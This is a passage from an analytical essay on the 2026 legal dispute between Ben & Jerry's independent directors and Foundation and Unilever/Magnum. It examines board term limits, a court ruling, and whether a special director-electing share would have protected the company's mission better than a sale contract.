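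The directors call this a purge. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules. The owners' argument depends on distinguishing the removal of a director, which the agreement forbids unless the class requests it, from a director becoming ineligible to serve again.

The directors' reading of the agreement seems stronger. The agreement excludes from the board only those directors from 2000 who opposed the takeover in certain ways, such as by refusing to sell their shares or publicly disparaging Unilever. It has no term limit, and it requires the owner to elect each class's nominees. A rule that disqualifies those nominees has much the same effect as refusing to elect them. The owners can reply that the agreement does not forbid ordinary rules on who may be a director, and that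 a bylaw can set them.

The two sides had also been fighting over Mittal. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) lists accusations that she had created a "toxic" workplace, breached confidentiality and wasted resources, for example by objecting to changes in ingredients. The Foundation rejects them all, and objects that the parent's litigation lawyers organised an audit during the lawsuit. Objecting to cheaper ingredients looks like part of the board's job. In March 2026 Mittal sued Unilever for defamation, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)).

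The Foundation lost its funding too. In December 2025 it asked to join the directors' lawsuit, after the parent company stopped payments that the Foundation said had already been approved. The court let it join in March 2026 (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Magnum maintains that its actions follow the merger agreement.

### The ruling of August 2026

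On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of the case. He ruled that the Class I directors and the Foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). Disputes about payments and the board's governance can continue, mainly against Magnum.

The ruling fits the 2000 enforcement terms fairly closely. Individual directors can enforce the promises about elections and removals, so it makes sense that the dispute over board seats survived. The claims about silencing the company concern its social mission, and claims of that kind belong to Ben & Jerry's itself. After the independent directors left the board, nobody who wanted to bring those claims could act for the company.

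Magnum welcomed the decision (Mishra (2026), in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*). Cohen, who has asked Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who share its values, said the dispute was about the company's "heart and soul" and whether it would keep taking unpopular stands (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

If the directors win their remaining claims, the court could order Magnum to elect their nominees. By then the board had lacked an independent majority for at least seven months, during which the owner could approve marketing, change products and appoint staff without one. The court could not easily undo any decisions made in that time.

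### The owners' side

Unilever's directors had their own duty under British law to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of the group, but its statements could cost the rest of the group money. Investors sold Unilever shares over a decision about one brand. Fortune also reports that Unilever lost sales in Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia because of anger at the West over Gaza. Pressure from both sides of the conflict gave the group a respectable reason to want its brands to say less.

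A board that picks its own members is also hard to hold accountable. Nobody outside the class could remove a Class I director, even one who had served for decades or performed badly. Nine years is a common benchmark, since Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a possible threat to a director's independence. Magnum would have a stronger case if it had applied the nine-year limit only to future service, because counting past years removed the chair and two colleagues at once, during a lawsuit against the owner.

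But the owners' duty to their shareholders does not excuse them from a contract. Unilever accepted the independent board to get the company, and its shareholders have had the profits since. If the bargain proved more expensive than expected, Unilever could have offered the directors something in return for changing it.

The agreement also achieved quite a lot. For about two decades Ben & Jerry's campaigned on climate change, racial justice and other causes under a parent that mostly did not interfere. The charitable payments continued long after the ten-year minimum. Without an independent board, the company would probably not have withdrawn from the Palestinian territories in 2021. Unilever might have allowed much of the campaigning anyway, since it helped to sell ice cream. The best evidence that the contract mattered therefore comes from the stands that were bad for business, which are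 also the ones over which the arrangement broke down.

### What a share does that a contract cannot

If Ben & Jerry's had issued the Foundation one special share in 2000, with the right to elect seven of the 11 directors, the independent majority would have survived Magnum's term limit. The Foundation could have vetoed the limit if Magnum had proposed it as a charter amendment that harmed the share's rights. If Magnum had imposed the limit through a bylaw instead, it would have applied to individual nominees, and the Foundation could have elected new ones the same day. Magnum would have had the burden of persuading a judge.

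| | Promise in a sale contract | Director-electing share |
|---|---|---|
| If the owner ignores it | The directors must sue and wait | The holder votes, and the owner must sue |
| Who can use it | The signatories and anyone the contract names | Whoever holds the share |
| If the company gets a new owner | Depends on whether the contract binds the buyer | Stays in the charter |
| Who can change it | The signatories, plus anyone with a right to enforce the term | The board and shareholders, with the holder's class vote |

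A special share also offers incomplete protection, because a merger can remove it if the charter lacks the right wording, and the owner of all the other shares still controls the budget. Magnum could have cut the Foundation's funding whoever sat on the board, and Google could have withheld computing power from an independent DeepMind. Neither sale had an outside enforcer like the attorneys general who hold OpenAI to its commitments.

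A sale contract could be stronger than these two were. For example, it could let an independent charity enforce the mission terms at the owner's expense, or buy the brand back at a set price after a breach. The right to buy would matter more than the right to sue, because the owner could lose the brand.

Ben & Jerry's had protective shares before the sale. The founders held Class B stock with ten votes a share, and the Foundation owned preferred stock with a separate vote on certain mergers. Page and Katz (2012) argue that the company's defences were strong enough for it to refuse the highest bid. They reject as a myth the widespread belief that the law forced the directors to accept it. The 2000 agreement removed those defences by requiring the company to convert the Class B stock into ordinary shares when Conopco asked, and to redeem the preferred stock before the merger took effect.

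Unilever would probably have paid less for a company whose board it could never control. If the special share had lowered the price by a tenth, shareholders would have received about $33 million less. A buyer gives up less by making a promise than by giving up votes, because it can reopen the promise later, so sellers who care about a mission have good reason to ask for the votes.
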